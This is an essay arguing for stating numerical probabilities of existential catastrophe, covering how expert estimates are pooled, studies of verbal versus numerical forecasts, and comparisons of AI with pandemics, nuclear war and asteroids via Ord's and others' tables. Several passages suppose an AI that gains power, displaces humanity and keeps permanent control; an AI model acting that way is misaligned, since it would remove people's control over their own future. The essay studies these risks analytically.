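# Pooling expert judgments and comparing AI with other catastrophic risks: the case for numerical probabilities

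## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People who study catastrophic risks, such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics and nuclear war, often put a percentage on how likely each disaster is. For AI, this figure is nicknamed P(doom). It is one person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past frequencies, and people disagree about whether to state one. One argument for stating a number is that others can combine it with other experts' numbers and compare it with the numbers for other hazards, neither of which they can do with a phrase such as "serious risk".

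Suppose a foundation asks three experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe this century. One calls it "serious", another "real", and the third "remote". None of them thinks the risk is zero, and the expert who wrote "remote" is presumably the least worried. But the foundation can't tell whether "real" means a higher risk than "serious", or whether two worried experts outweigh a calm one, and by how much. It also has to weigh pandemics and nuclear war, whose specialists have described the risks in words too. If the pandemic specialist also writes "serious", the foundation can't tell whether the two risks are equal or the two specialists just chose the same word.

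Suppose the same three experts now write 20%, 5% and 0.1%. The foundation can take the median, 5%, or the mean, about 8.4%. It can also see that "real" and "remote", which might have sounded fairly close, differ by a factor of fifty. Suppose too that the pandemic specialist gives 3% and the nuclear specialist 1% (all these figures are invented). AI then ranks first on both the median and the mean, but last if the 0.1% expert is right, so the foundation knows that the disagreement about AI is worth paying someone to investigate.

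The five people may still have answered different questions. Perhaps the 20% covers any disaster that kills hundreds of millions, and the 0.1% covers extinction only. Their estimates can be pooled whether or not the questions match, which is a large part of what worries critics.

American intelligence analysts ran into the problem of expressing probabilities in words in 1951, when an official estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls telling a State Department reader that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. This jolted the reader, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had worked on the text together, and thought they agreed on its wording, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

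Kent's advice does not entirely support the case for numbers, though. He also wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", on its own, for developments that they had to report but whose odds they could not estimate from the evidence. A sceptic could say that extinction by AI is one of these.

Opinions expressed in words are also hard to tabulate. For *Database of existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) set out to collect every published figure, on the view that even poor estimates are probably better than phrases like "plausible". A reader suggested a remark by the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought humans would be wiped out this century. MichaelA added the quotation but left the estimate column empty, because even this blunt remark didn't make clear that Tipler meant a chance above 50%, or that he meant extinction rather than the end of civilisation as we know it.

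### The argument in premises

Laid out step by step, with the dispute that attaches to each step, the argument is this:

1. Anyone who acts on the advice of several experts needs one combined view of each hazard. Few people deny this outright. The quarrel is over the formula, because the median, the mean and other pooling rules can turn the same list of answers into quite different views.
2. Anyone who divides money or effort among hazards needs all the hazards on one scale. People who favour ranking without probabilities dispute how much of a scale that has to be, since an order from most to least serious may be enough.
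3. Words supply neither the combined view nor the scale. Advocates of ranking contest half of this: a careful panel can agree on an order without stating a single percentage.
4. Numerical probabilities supply both. Critics aim their main objection at this premise, because figures that concern different events, time spans or assumptions only look as if they share a scale. Studies in which a single panel judges every hazard are a test of it.
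5. So experts should state numbers. The dispute about error concerns this last step. Pooling might cancel individual mistakes, or it might carry a mistake that most experts share straight into the ranking.

Premise 4 combines a claim about pooling estimates with a claim about comparing risks, and either can be true without the other. A group of AI specialists might answer one well-defined question and produce a good pooled figure that can't be compared with the nuclear figure, because the nuclear specialists answered a different question. Conversely, one person's numbers for five hazards may be comparable with each other but unsuitable for averaging with anyone else's.

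The move from 4 to 5 also relies on the unstated assumption that the numbers carry enough information to improve on what the decision-maker would have done without them. Three people who know nothing can still give percentages, and those percentages can be averaged. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they use the term "pseudo-quantification". They do accept that governments have to prioritise, and they note that governments worry little about alien invasion, which comes close to accepting premise 2. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for such rare and unprecedented events are useful in general and can be useful for policy.

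### Why three proponents want numbers

People ask for numerical probabilities for different reasons, and some of those reasons would still hold if premise 4 were false.

In *The Precipice*, a survey of threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Ord (2020) gives a personal estimate of the probability of each. Ord writes that some people avoid figures because they don't want to be pinned down, whereas "I'd love to be pinned down". A stated number lets other people see where the author has gone wrong and improve on it. Ord also objects to phrases like "highly unlikely", which some readers take to mean one in four and others one in 50. The phrase also suggests that a risk is small enough to ignore, but even a small probability of extinction may matter a great deal.

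Letting others correct an estimate is a good reason to put a number on it, but they can't rely on the usual method of comparing forecasts with outcomes. A weather forecaster who says 20% too often finds out from the weather that follows. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecast, and a century without extinction is weak evidence against a 5% estimate. Others can still correct the reasoning behind the estimate, such as its assumptions about timing or about how likely safety measures are to fail. The number is therefore mostly useful for exposing disagreements, and it need not be very exact to do that. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's own caveat that the figures should show the right order of magnitude.

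Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, wants policy debates to have a "reference set of probabilities". In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that in congressional hearings and workshops everyone assumes the risk from AI is big enough to matter, but hardly anyone states a starting point. With a reference set, a participant can say that the experts who gave those probabilities are far too worried, or not worried enough, and explain what they missed. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, points out that someone who calls AI risk "high" could mean 2%, which is high given the stakes, or 40%, or 80%.

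Karger compares this with inflation, for which economists have surveyed professional forecasters since the 1960s. The comparison is a little generous to extinction forecasts, because economists can regularly check inflation forecasts against published figures. But Karger grants that the experts and the accurate forecasters might both be mistaken, and that researchers don't yet know how to elicit very low probabilities properly. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal report on the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also concede limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with unprecedented events. The forecasts can still serve as a baseline for argument even if they are wrong, provided their terms are clearly defined.

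Katja Grace leads the survey behind Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which the median researcher put about 5% on human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she answers the charge that nobody has a valid basis for such forecasts by arguing that policy already rests on guesses. A government that chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it has guessed at the size of the benefits and harms, whether or not anyone wrote the guess down. Where no trustworthy model exists, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever is in charge. She adds that even rough answers are enough to refute the frequent claim that no one who works in AI worries about extinction.

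Grace calls the figures rough estimates and thinks they are often a better reason to commission serious analysis than to act on the exact numbers. Her argument shows that decision-makers can't avoid guessing, but it doesn't quite show that the guess has to be a probability. If a safety programme is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 1%, its funder only has to guess whether the risk is above 1%. The case for a specific probability is stronger when many programmes with different thresholds compete for the same money, which is the usual situation for a funder.

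### Probabilities that measure belief

A percentage for AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, which is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something will happen. It doesn't require past frequencies. The standard way to define it is through betting. In the account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. An expert who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% thinks £20 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if one happens, while an expert who puts it at 0.1% thinks 10p is fair.

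The encyclopedia mentions a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, bet on the end of the world and stood to win a million pounds. Such bets are a problem for the theory because a prize is worth nothing to a winner who can't spend it. Philosophers can avoid part of this problem by asking what price a person regards as fair, without an actual bet, and by counting the prize in units of value instead of pounds. They can also widen the notion of a bet. Frank Ramsey, who worked out much of this theory in the 1920s, observed that in a sense every decision is a bet. Grace's remark about policy is the same idea applied to governments.

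Expressing probabilities as betting prices also makes it possible to check whether an expert's judgments are consistent. Suppose an expert will buy or sell £100 tickets on "AI causes human extinction" at £5, on "a pandemic causes human extinction" at £3, and on "one or the other does" at £6. Suppose also that at most one of the two can happen, since humanity can go extinct only once. An opponent can sell the expert the two separate tickets for £8, buy the joint ticket for £6, and keep £2 whatever happens, because any payout on one side cancels the payout on the other. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The expert can avoid it by following the rules of probability, which here put the joint ticket at £8. This test can't be applied to an expert who describes the risks only as "serious", "real" and "fairly serious overall".

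However, consistency is a weak test. The experts at 20%, 5% and 0.1% can all pass it, and the rules of probability give no way to choose among them. According to the encyclopedia, a person may also have no single fair price, because they may refuse to bet, or may buy only at one price and sell only at a higher one. In that case, the honest answer is a range. According to a University of Cambridge article on communicating risk, people are right to be less happy about giving concrete numbers under deep uncertainty.

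### Odds, medians and means

A probability can also be expressed as odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. So 20% is odds of 1 to 4, 5% is 1 to 19, and 0.1% is 1 to 999. Which of the three experts is the outlier depends on whether we subtract percentages or divide odds. By subtraction, the outlier is the 20% expert, who is 15 points above the middle answer, while the 0.1% expert is only 4.9 points below it. The 0.1% expert becomes the outlier when we divide the odds, because theirs are more than fifty times smaller than the middle expert's, while the 20% expert's are less than five times larger.

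The median and mean also respond differently to changes in extreme estimates. If the most worried expert goes from 20% to 60%, the median stays at 5% but the mean rises from 8.4% to 21.7%. If the calmest expert goes from 0.1% to one in a million, the median still doesn't change, and the mean falls only to 8.3%. Extreme alarm can therefore raise a mean of percentages a lot, while extreme scepticism barely lowers it. That isn't obviously a fault, since someone who fears a disaster may want alarm to count, but anyone who reads "the average expert thinks" should know which average was used.

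### Existential and global catastrophes

Two people can also give different probabilities because they have different disasters in mind. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but also an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. A new dark age that eventually ended would not count, however terrible it was. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, and Karger's tournament set the threshold at 10% of the world's population dying within five years. Neither category contains the other. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but people might recover completely, while a permanent dictatorship could end humanity's prospects without mass death.

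Estimates depend heavily on which event is being forecast. In that tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. Yet even specialists use the terms loosely. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, treats existential and global catastrophe as roughly synonymous. Karger recalls that definitions in earlier writing on AI risk ranged from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction, and that his team spent about six months wording its questions before asking anyone for a number.

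People who accept all this still disagree about what to do, and fall into three groups. Proponents of numbers hold that experts should state probabilities, because without them nobody can pool the experts' judgments or compare AI with other hazards. Critics reply that any differences between those judgments in event, time span, assumptions or method carry over into the pooled or compared figure, where they are harder to see than in words. A middle group would rank the hazards by seriousness without giving probabilities, since a ranking is often all a funder needs to act.

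## The case for pooling: experts' numbers can be averaged, their words cannot

If three experts describe the risk from AI to a foundation as "serious", "real" and "remote", the foundation will still form an overall impression of the risk. People often combine verbal judgments like this. The worry is that they do it by habit, without choosing a method, and may end up with an impression that none of the experts holds. Psychologists have tested this by giving people two forecasts of the same event, in words or in numbers, and asking what they conclude from them.

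### Two forecasts of "likely"

*Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight studies with 7,334 participants. In one of them, participants read forecasts from two fictional financial advisers, then judged how likely a stock was to rise over a year. Some participants read "rather likely" from both advisers, and others read the same range of percentages from both. They answered on ten-point scales whose steps were labelled with either ranges of percentages (0–9%, 10–19% and so on) or phrases, starting with "nearly impossible". "Rather likely" and 60–69% were both step 7.

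A reader who thinks the second adviser is repeating the first should answer 7. *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, an article from Gaertig's business school, Chicago Booth, reports that more than 29% of the people who read words chose 8, 9 or 10, which made them more confident than either adviser. Almost 90% of the people who read numbers went no higher than the advisers' figure. Mislavsky and Gaertig call it "counting" when a reader ends up closer to certainty than any adviser, as if each forecast added to the last.

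The difference also appeared with real baseball games and when participants bet money on a football game. For improbable events, counting lowered readers' estimates, so when two advisers both said "rather unlikely", some readers thought the event less likely than either adviser did. Dinerstein, in *How to Combine Experts' Predictions*, a summary for the American Council on Science and Health, adds that the effect grew with the number of advisers up to about five and then levelled off.

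The paper's subtitle ends "likely and likely is very likely", which slightly overstates the result. In the stock study, about 70% of the people who read words didn't count, though the gap of roughly 20 percentage points between words and numbers is enough to shift a group's average impression. The participants were members of the public answering online, not officials weighing expert advice. Nobody knows quite why people count. Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations and found little support for any of them. Dinerstein reports that telling participants the advisers had different sources made no difference, which is odd, because counting would make most sense when the sources differ.

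### The direction of a phrase

*Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) looked for the cause in the wording. Positive phrases such as "there is a chance" draw attention to the event happening, while negative phrases such as "it is not completely certain" draw attention to it not happening, even though readers take the second to mean a higher probability. Mislavsky and Gaertig had used "likely" and "unlikely", so their positive phrases always went with high probabilities and their negative phrases with low ones. Teigen and colleagues separated the wording from the probability. They gave 597 people in Britain and Ireland a stock forecast from one analyst, asked for a rating from 1 to 10, then added an identical forecast from another analyst and asked again.

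| What both analysts said | What the phrase meant to readers | Average change in rating after the second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| "30–40% likely" | | +0.55 |
| "60–70% likely" | | +0.50 |
| "a chance" | 42% | +0.86 |
| "rather likely" | 68% | +1.01 |
| "rather unlikely" | 27% | −0.66 |
| "not completely certain" | 52% | −0.52 |

A second "a chance" raised the rating, and a second "not completely certain" lowered it. The direction of the phrase therefore seems to matter more than the probability behind it, because the ratings would have moved the other way if people were just pushing low probabilities lower and high ones higher.

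This is a problem for anyone who collects verbal opinions about extinction. An expert who thinks it improbable can write "there is a small chance" or "it is unlikely" and mean the same probability. If the result carries over, a funder who reads "a small chance" in five letters will end up more worried than any of the five experts, and a funder who reads "unlikely" in all five will end up less worried. The choice of phrase can also depend on how an estimate has changed. Teigen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were readier to call a 30% chance of rain "unlikely" when it had fallen from 50% than when it had risen from 10%. When it had risen, a positive phrase such as "a small chance" fitted better. Two experts who now both estimate 3%, one after lowering their estimate and the other after raising it, may therefore move a funder in opposite directions.

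In another experiment, some of the 920 participants judged each forecast separately, and others judged a pair of differing forecasts from two analysts. Separate judgments of "a chance" and "rather likely" averaged 50%, but people who saw the pair said 54%. For "rather unlikely" and "not completely certain", the figure fell from 40% to 33%. For the numerical ranges 30–40% and 60–70%, it moved only from 48% to 50%.

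The researchers also asked readers whether the two analysts agreed. Those who read numbers thought the analysts disagreed, while those who read either pair of phrases thought they agreed. Part of this difference may be justified, since readers put the numerical forecasts 26 points apart and the verbal ones only about 20, but 20 points is still a large disagreement to miss. This may be the most useful finding for a funder, because disagreement among experts is often what is most worth investigating.

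The same experiments give less support to the idea that people average numbers. Two identical numerical forecasts also raised the rating, by about half as much as two positive phrases did. Teigen and colleagues suspect that Mislavsky and Gaertig saw little of this effect because every step on their scale had a label, so participants who had read the same range twice could tick the box showing that range.

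The order of the forecasts made an even bigger difference. When 477 people saw two different forecasts in sequence, those who read 30–40% and then 60–70% gave an average rating of 6.1, while those who read them in the opposite order gave 4.7. People who were averaging the forecasts would have given the same rating in either order. Order affected ratings more when the forecasts were in numbers than when they were in words.

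### Arithmetic with words

People don't reliably average numbers by feel, but Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) asked them to do it deliberately in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*. In four experiments, with 213, 201, 26 and 343 participants, people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities, given either as words or as numbers such as 0.75. Their answers were more accurate with exact numbers, and also more coherent, meaning more consistent with the rules of probability. (A product of four probabilities, for instance, can't be larger than the smallest of them.) This was true of intelligence analysts as well as other people, and calculator use didn't account for it. Part of the reason was that people given numbers tended to work the answer out, while people given words more often guessed.

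Multiplication matters because many arguments for an AI catastrophe involve several steps, all of which have to happen. If each of four steps has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four happen is 24%. A reader who is told four times that a step is "likely" could easily conclude that the catastrophe is likely too.

The last of the four experiments also tested ranges, such as 0.70 to 0.80, and people did no better with these than with words. This is a problem for proponents of numbers, because a range may be all that an honest expert on AI can offer. In *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a review of this research, Dhami and Mandel (2022) recommend exact numbers for decisions with serious consequences, but accept that in complicated problems an exact number can misrepresent what is known, and that a range may then be the best available option.

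Ranges are probably less of a problem for a survey team than for a reader doing sums in their head, because the team can use a spreadsheet to average the lower ends and the upper ends of three hundred ranges. To average three hundred phrases, somebody must first decide what numbers each phrase stands for. Official scales try to settle this by tying words to number ranges.

Teigen and colleagues' forecasts all lay between roughly 25% and 70%, far above most estimates of extinction risk. Dhami and Mandel collect evidence suggesting that words convey small probabilities even less well. On average a person uses no more than about ten different probability phrases, and readers take phrases meant for chances below 10% to mean much higher chances. An expert who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and one who puts it at one in a million might both write "very unlikely", and a reader might take both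 to mean something like 10%.

### When it is right to go past the average

Counting is sometimes the correct response, although it looks like a mistake in most of these experiments. Suppose a reader and two experts all start at even odds, 1 to 1, on whether an event will happen. The experts then study entirely separate evidence, and each arrives at 60%, which is odds of 1.5. Each expert's evidence must therefore be 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the event is coming as if it isn't. The reader should use both pieces of evidence, which gives odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of about 69%. If the experts had studied the same evidence, the second answer would have added nothing, and the reader should settle on 60%.

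In *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues propose a family of rules for revising one's probabilities after learning someone else's. The simplest, "upco", multiplies the odds, as in this example. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) cites a proof that upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own when the opinions are about an objective chance, such as the bias of a coin.

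Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether ordinary readers can tell when experts' evidence is separate. Participants estimated an imaginary tennis doubles team's chance of winning after hearing from two scouts. In some matches both scouts had watched both players, and in others each scout had watched a different player. Participants knew the players had been paired at random, so one player's skill gave no clue to the other's. Among 241 people, a second, identical forecast moved estimates towards certainty by 0.38 points on a nine-point scale when the scouts had separate evidence, and by 0.22 points when they had the same evidence. Forecasts in words again moved estimates further than numerical ones, by 0.45 points against 0.15.

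People given numbers responded to separate evidence about as much as people given words did, although Strueder and Windschitl had expected them to average by rote and ignore where the forecasts came from. A follow-up with 238 people and slightly differing forecasts gave a similar result. So words don't seem to make readers any worse at this judgment. In both studies, though, the effect of separate evidence was weak or absent for forecasts below 50%, where most estimates of extinction lie. The experiment also made it very obvious that the evidence was independent, whereas AI experts read many of the same papers and have heard each other's arguments, so it is hard to say how much of their evidence is separate.

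The probability the experts started from also matters, especially when the probabilities are small. Suppose two experts with separate evidence each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. If both started at 50%, each has found strong evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined odds are 1 to 361, or about 0.3%. If both started at 1%, each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by about five, and the combined probability is about 22%. The average is 5% in both cases. Extremizing, which pushes an average away from 50% to allow for separate evidence, would lower that 5%, but it should be raised if the experts started at 1%.

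An average can lose information even when the forecasters are very good. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives an example with two calibrated experts, which means that when either says 1/3, for example, the event happens about a third of the time. Suppose they make forecasts for 90 days. One expert says 1/3 for the first 60 days and 2/3 for the last 30. The other says 2/3 for the first 30 days and 1/3 for the last 60. Since both are calibrated, the event happens on 20 of the first 30 days and on 20 of the last 30. But it happens on only 20 of the first 60 days, all of them in the first 30. So it never happens in the middle 30 days, even though both experts say 1/3 and the average of their forecasts is therefore also 1/3.

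That deduction needs both numbers and a long record of forecasts and outcomes, and nobody has such a record for extinction. For a panel on AI risk, the example mostly shows that two experts who give the same figure may together know something that the figure doesn't reflect.

Numbers therefore have a more modest advantage over words, which is that other people can check how a reader combined them. People often combine numbers badly, and the right method depends on facts about the experts' evidence that the numbers don't contain. But if a funder reads two forecasts of 60% and concludes 69%, a colleague can work out that the funder multiplied the odds, and can object that both experts took their 60% from the same report. If the funder reads "likely" twice and concludes "quite likely", the colleague can't tell whether the funder averaged the forecasts and just prefers that phrase, or treated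 the second forecast as further evidence, or had a good reason to do so, and the funder may not know either.

### What a pooled figure is for

How accurate a pooled figure has to be depends on its use. As a summary of many views, it only has to be right about the people who answered. The median of about 5% in Grace and colleagues' survey describes what AI researchers think, whether the true risk is zero or 50%. It can still be a bad summary, for example if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Pooling also hides the disagreement that individual numbers show. A hundred experts who all say 5% have the same mean as fifty who say 0.1% and fifty who say 9.9%, so a survey team should publish the spread along with the average.

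A baseline for disagreement, such as Karger's "reference set of probabilities", needs even less accuracy, because people can argue usefully from a wrong figure as long as its terms are clear. But a poor baseline can still do harm, since people tend to treat the first figure they hear as sensible and anything far from it as eccentric.

People can also track a pooled figure over time to see whether experts are becoming more or less worried. This requires consistency more than accuracy. If every expert always doubles the true probability, a rise from 4% to 8% still correctly shows that the risk has doubled. But researchers have to ask the same kind of people the same question each time and pool the answers in the same way. If the least worried of the foundation's three experts, who answered 0.1%, doesn't reply the following year, the median jumps from 5% to 12.5% although nobody has changed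 their mind. Anyone who looks at the individual numbers can see what happened. If the experts answered in words, even a real change might not show up, because an expert who moves from 5% to 12% may go on calling the risk "real".

In some fields, forecasters can also compare their figures with what happened. Dhami and Mandel point to geopolitical forecasting and intelligence analysis, where researchers have used numerical forecasts to measure accuracy, identify methods that improve it, and give analysts feedback. Extinction forecasters don't get such feedback on their forecasts of extinction itself.

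The accuracy of a pooled estimate matters most when somebody wants to act on its size. A funder who would pay for a safety programme if the risk were 5%, but not if it were 0.5%, needs to know whether 5% is roughly right. An average that faithfully summarises three hundred opinions won't help that funder much if the opinions are all ten times too high.

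## The case for comparing: one table for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids

A percentage for AI risk is hard to judge on its own. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called her outlook techno-optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who recount this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would reserve that label for people whose figure is about a thousand times lower. Ord's figure is lower than Khan's, at 10%, yet he ranks AI above every other threat to humanity's future. A reader who can't decide whether 10% is a lot can at least compare it with the 0.1% Ord gives nuclear war.

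### Ord's table

Ord's figures come from a table in *The Precipice*. Each is his estimate of the chance that a hazard causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Wiblin read out most of the rows in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
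| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
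| All hazards together | 1 in 6 | 17% |

Unaligned AI is, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values. The "other" human-made risks include nanotechnology, lasting dystopias and microbes from other planets. The rows add up to about 19%, slightly more than the total, partly because humanity can lose its future only once. If the hazards were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%, and rounding can explain the remaining gap.

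The first four rows make up about 98% of that sum. Ord points out that the total therefore depends heavily on a few of the least understood risks, and concludes that better estimates of those risks should be a priority.

Ord reached the 10% for AI in two steps. He puts the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, which roughly matched the overall view of AI experts at the time. If that happens, he gives humanity an 80% chance of staying in charge of its future, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The worry about losing control rests on an analogy with other animals. Humans control their own future, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, because of their unusual mental abilities, and a more intelligent system would take that advantage away. The analogy gives a reason to worry, but it fits a 5% or 60% chance of losing control to such a system about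 as well as it fits Ord's 20%.

The natural hazards have a firmer basis. Our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping people out in each century, the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk is below about 1 in 2,000 per century. (A species that faced exactly that risk would have a 37% chance of lasting 2,000 centuries.)

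The record sets no such limit on the risk from engineered pandemics, because nobody could engineer one until recently. Ord thinks they are over 300 times as dangerous as natural pandemics. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing every host doesn't help them spread, whereas a weapons programme or a cult might aim for mass death.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book about these risks without giving numbers, but he doesn't think the book's arguments will compel readers to accept his. He offers them only as orders of magnitude, and he writes in the table's caption that each could easily be three times too high or too low. With that margin, AI could be anywhere from about 3% to 30% and engineered pandemics from about 1% to 10%, so either could be the larger risk. Nuclear war would still be at most 0.3%, a tenth of the lowest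 figure for AI. The rough ordering therefore holds if the margin is right, although a factor of three seems narrow for events that have never happened.

### What Ord has changed since

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed four of the hazards but gave no new numbers. He said the earlier estimates were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much. He thought the climate risk had fallen, because emissions were clearly below the worst of the standard scenarios. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

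The nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching expiry of the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States. He saw changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. For example, competition between large technology companies had made AI more dangerous, but governments had started to take the danger seriously.

Ord's table gave climate change and nuclear war the same figure. He has since reported a change, so he presumably no longer considers the two risks equal. But he described the change only in words, so a reader can't tell whether he now thinks nuclear war is twice as risky as climate change or five times as risky.

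Ord's figure for AI may have changed too. His most recent estimate in AI Impacts' list of published AI risk estimates is the 10% from 2020. But in an interview by Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world, with an 80% interval from roughly three years to more than a hundred. That implies a 50% to 90% chance that such AI arrives within a century. If he still gave humanity an 80% chance of staying in charge, his estimate for AI would now be between 10% and 18%. He may well have changed the 80% chance too.

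### Earlier estimates

Ord's ordering resembles one from twelve years earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are some of the medians:

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
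| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Of these hazards, AI is the least likely to kill a million people but is tied for the most likely to cause extinction. A funder who wants to prevent extinction would therefore have very different priorities from one who wants to prevent any disaster that kills a million people. AI's median estimate is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so the participants apparently thought that AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone.

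The survey and Ord's table both put AI first, then engineered pandemics, nuclear war and natural pandemics. Their totals are also close, at 19% and 17%. But this agreement is weak evidence that the order is right, because Sandberg, Bostrom and Ord all worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The survey was also informal and apparently very small. The researcher Michael Aird (forum name MichaelA) cites a later paper that counts only 13 participants. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, and they note that some may have meant zero.

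Aird believed that these few guesses had nevertheless influenced many people's decisions, including Aird's own choice of career, and expected Ord's table to do the same for perhaps another dozen years. This was one reason Aird built the database of existential risk estimates. Aird hoped that readers who saw many figures side by side would be less likely to anchor on one, and provided a blank spreadsheet so that people could write down their own estimates first. A large collection can still be biased in one direction, because the people who make such estimates tend to be unusually worried about extinction.

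### A reassessment 200 times lower

Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, reached far lower figures than Ord. The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Fodor breaks the AI risk into four steps:

- AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything arrives within a century (50%).
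- It gains the power to displace humanity (10%).
- It has a reason to do so (10%).
- It wipes humanity out or keeps control permanently (10%).

Multiplying these gives 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Fodor divides the risk from engineered pandemics into five steps: a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible, then 10% that the technology to make it arrives in time, 20% that somebody makes and releases it, 10% that public health measures fail in every major country, and 10% that no treatment or vaccine comes soon enough. The result is 1 in 500,000. These figures would move AI below nuclear war and climate change in Ord's table, and engineered pandemics almost to the bottom, just above asteroids.

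The 1% reflects how hard it is to kill everyone. If about 7,000 survivors could keep the species going, a pathogen would have to cause the deaths of more than 99.9999% of people. The Zaire strain of Ebola, the deadliest disease Fodor knows of that spreads readily between people, kills about 90% of those infected.

On AI, Fodor argues that intelligence isn't enough to gain power. Hitler and Stalin weren't the greatest minds of their generation, and they rose by taking over existing organisations and making people loyal or afraid, which Fodor thinks would be difficult for a system without a body. Fodor also doubts that the AI methods of 2020 could lead to general intelligence. Later systems have made some of those doubts outdated, but the doubts hardly affect the result, because Fodor still gives such AI a 50% chance of arriving.

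Ord and Fodor both give a 50% chance that AI surpasses humans, so their whole disagreement about AI is over what happens next. Ord gives a 20% chance of catastrophe after that point, and Fodor gives 0.1%.

Fodor judges the last three AI steps "unlikely" and then sets that word at 10%. In Teigen and colleagues' experiments, readers took the similar phrase "rather unlikely" to mean 27%. Using 27% for the same verbal judgments would have put Fodor's estimate of the AI risk at about 1%, twenty times higher.

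Some of the probabilities for later steps also look too low, because each should assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If public health measures had failed in every major country, vaccine laboratories would probably be struggling too. And AI that had both the power and the motive to displace humanity might well have a more than 10% chance of keeping control.

Fodor asks readers not to take the figures very seriously, but defends setting out the steps because anyone who disagrees can see which one to dispute. Ord's book doesn't set out steps for its estimates, which he says draw on more than the arguments in its chapters. He gave a two-step calculation in the interview, but most of the disputed questions fall within one step, the 20%.

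Fodor still wants risk estimates to be as accurate as possible, for much the same reason that proponents of numerical probabilities do. If one hazard is a hundred times riskier than another, people should divide their efforts between them differently than if the two were about equally risky.

### Where the next dollar should go

How they should divide them depends on more than the probabilities. Cause prioritization means comparing problems to decide where the next unit of money or effort does the most good. For a hazard, a simple version of the calculation is:

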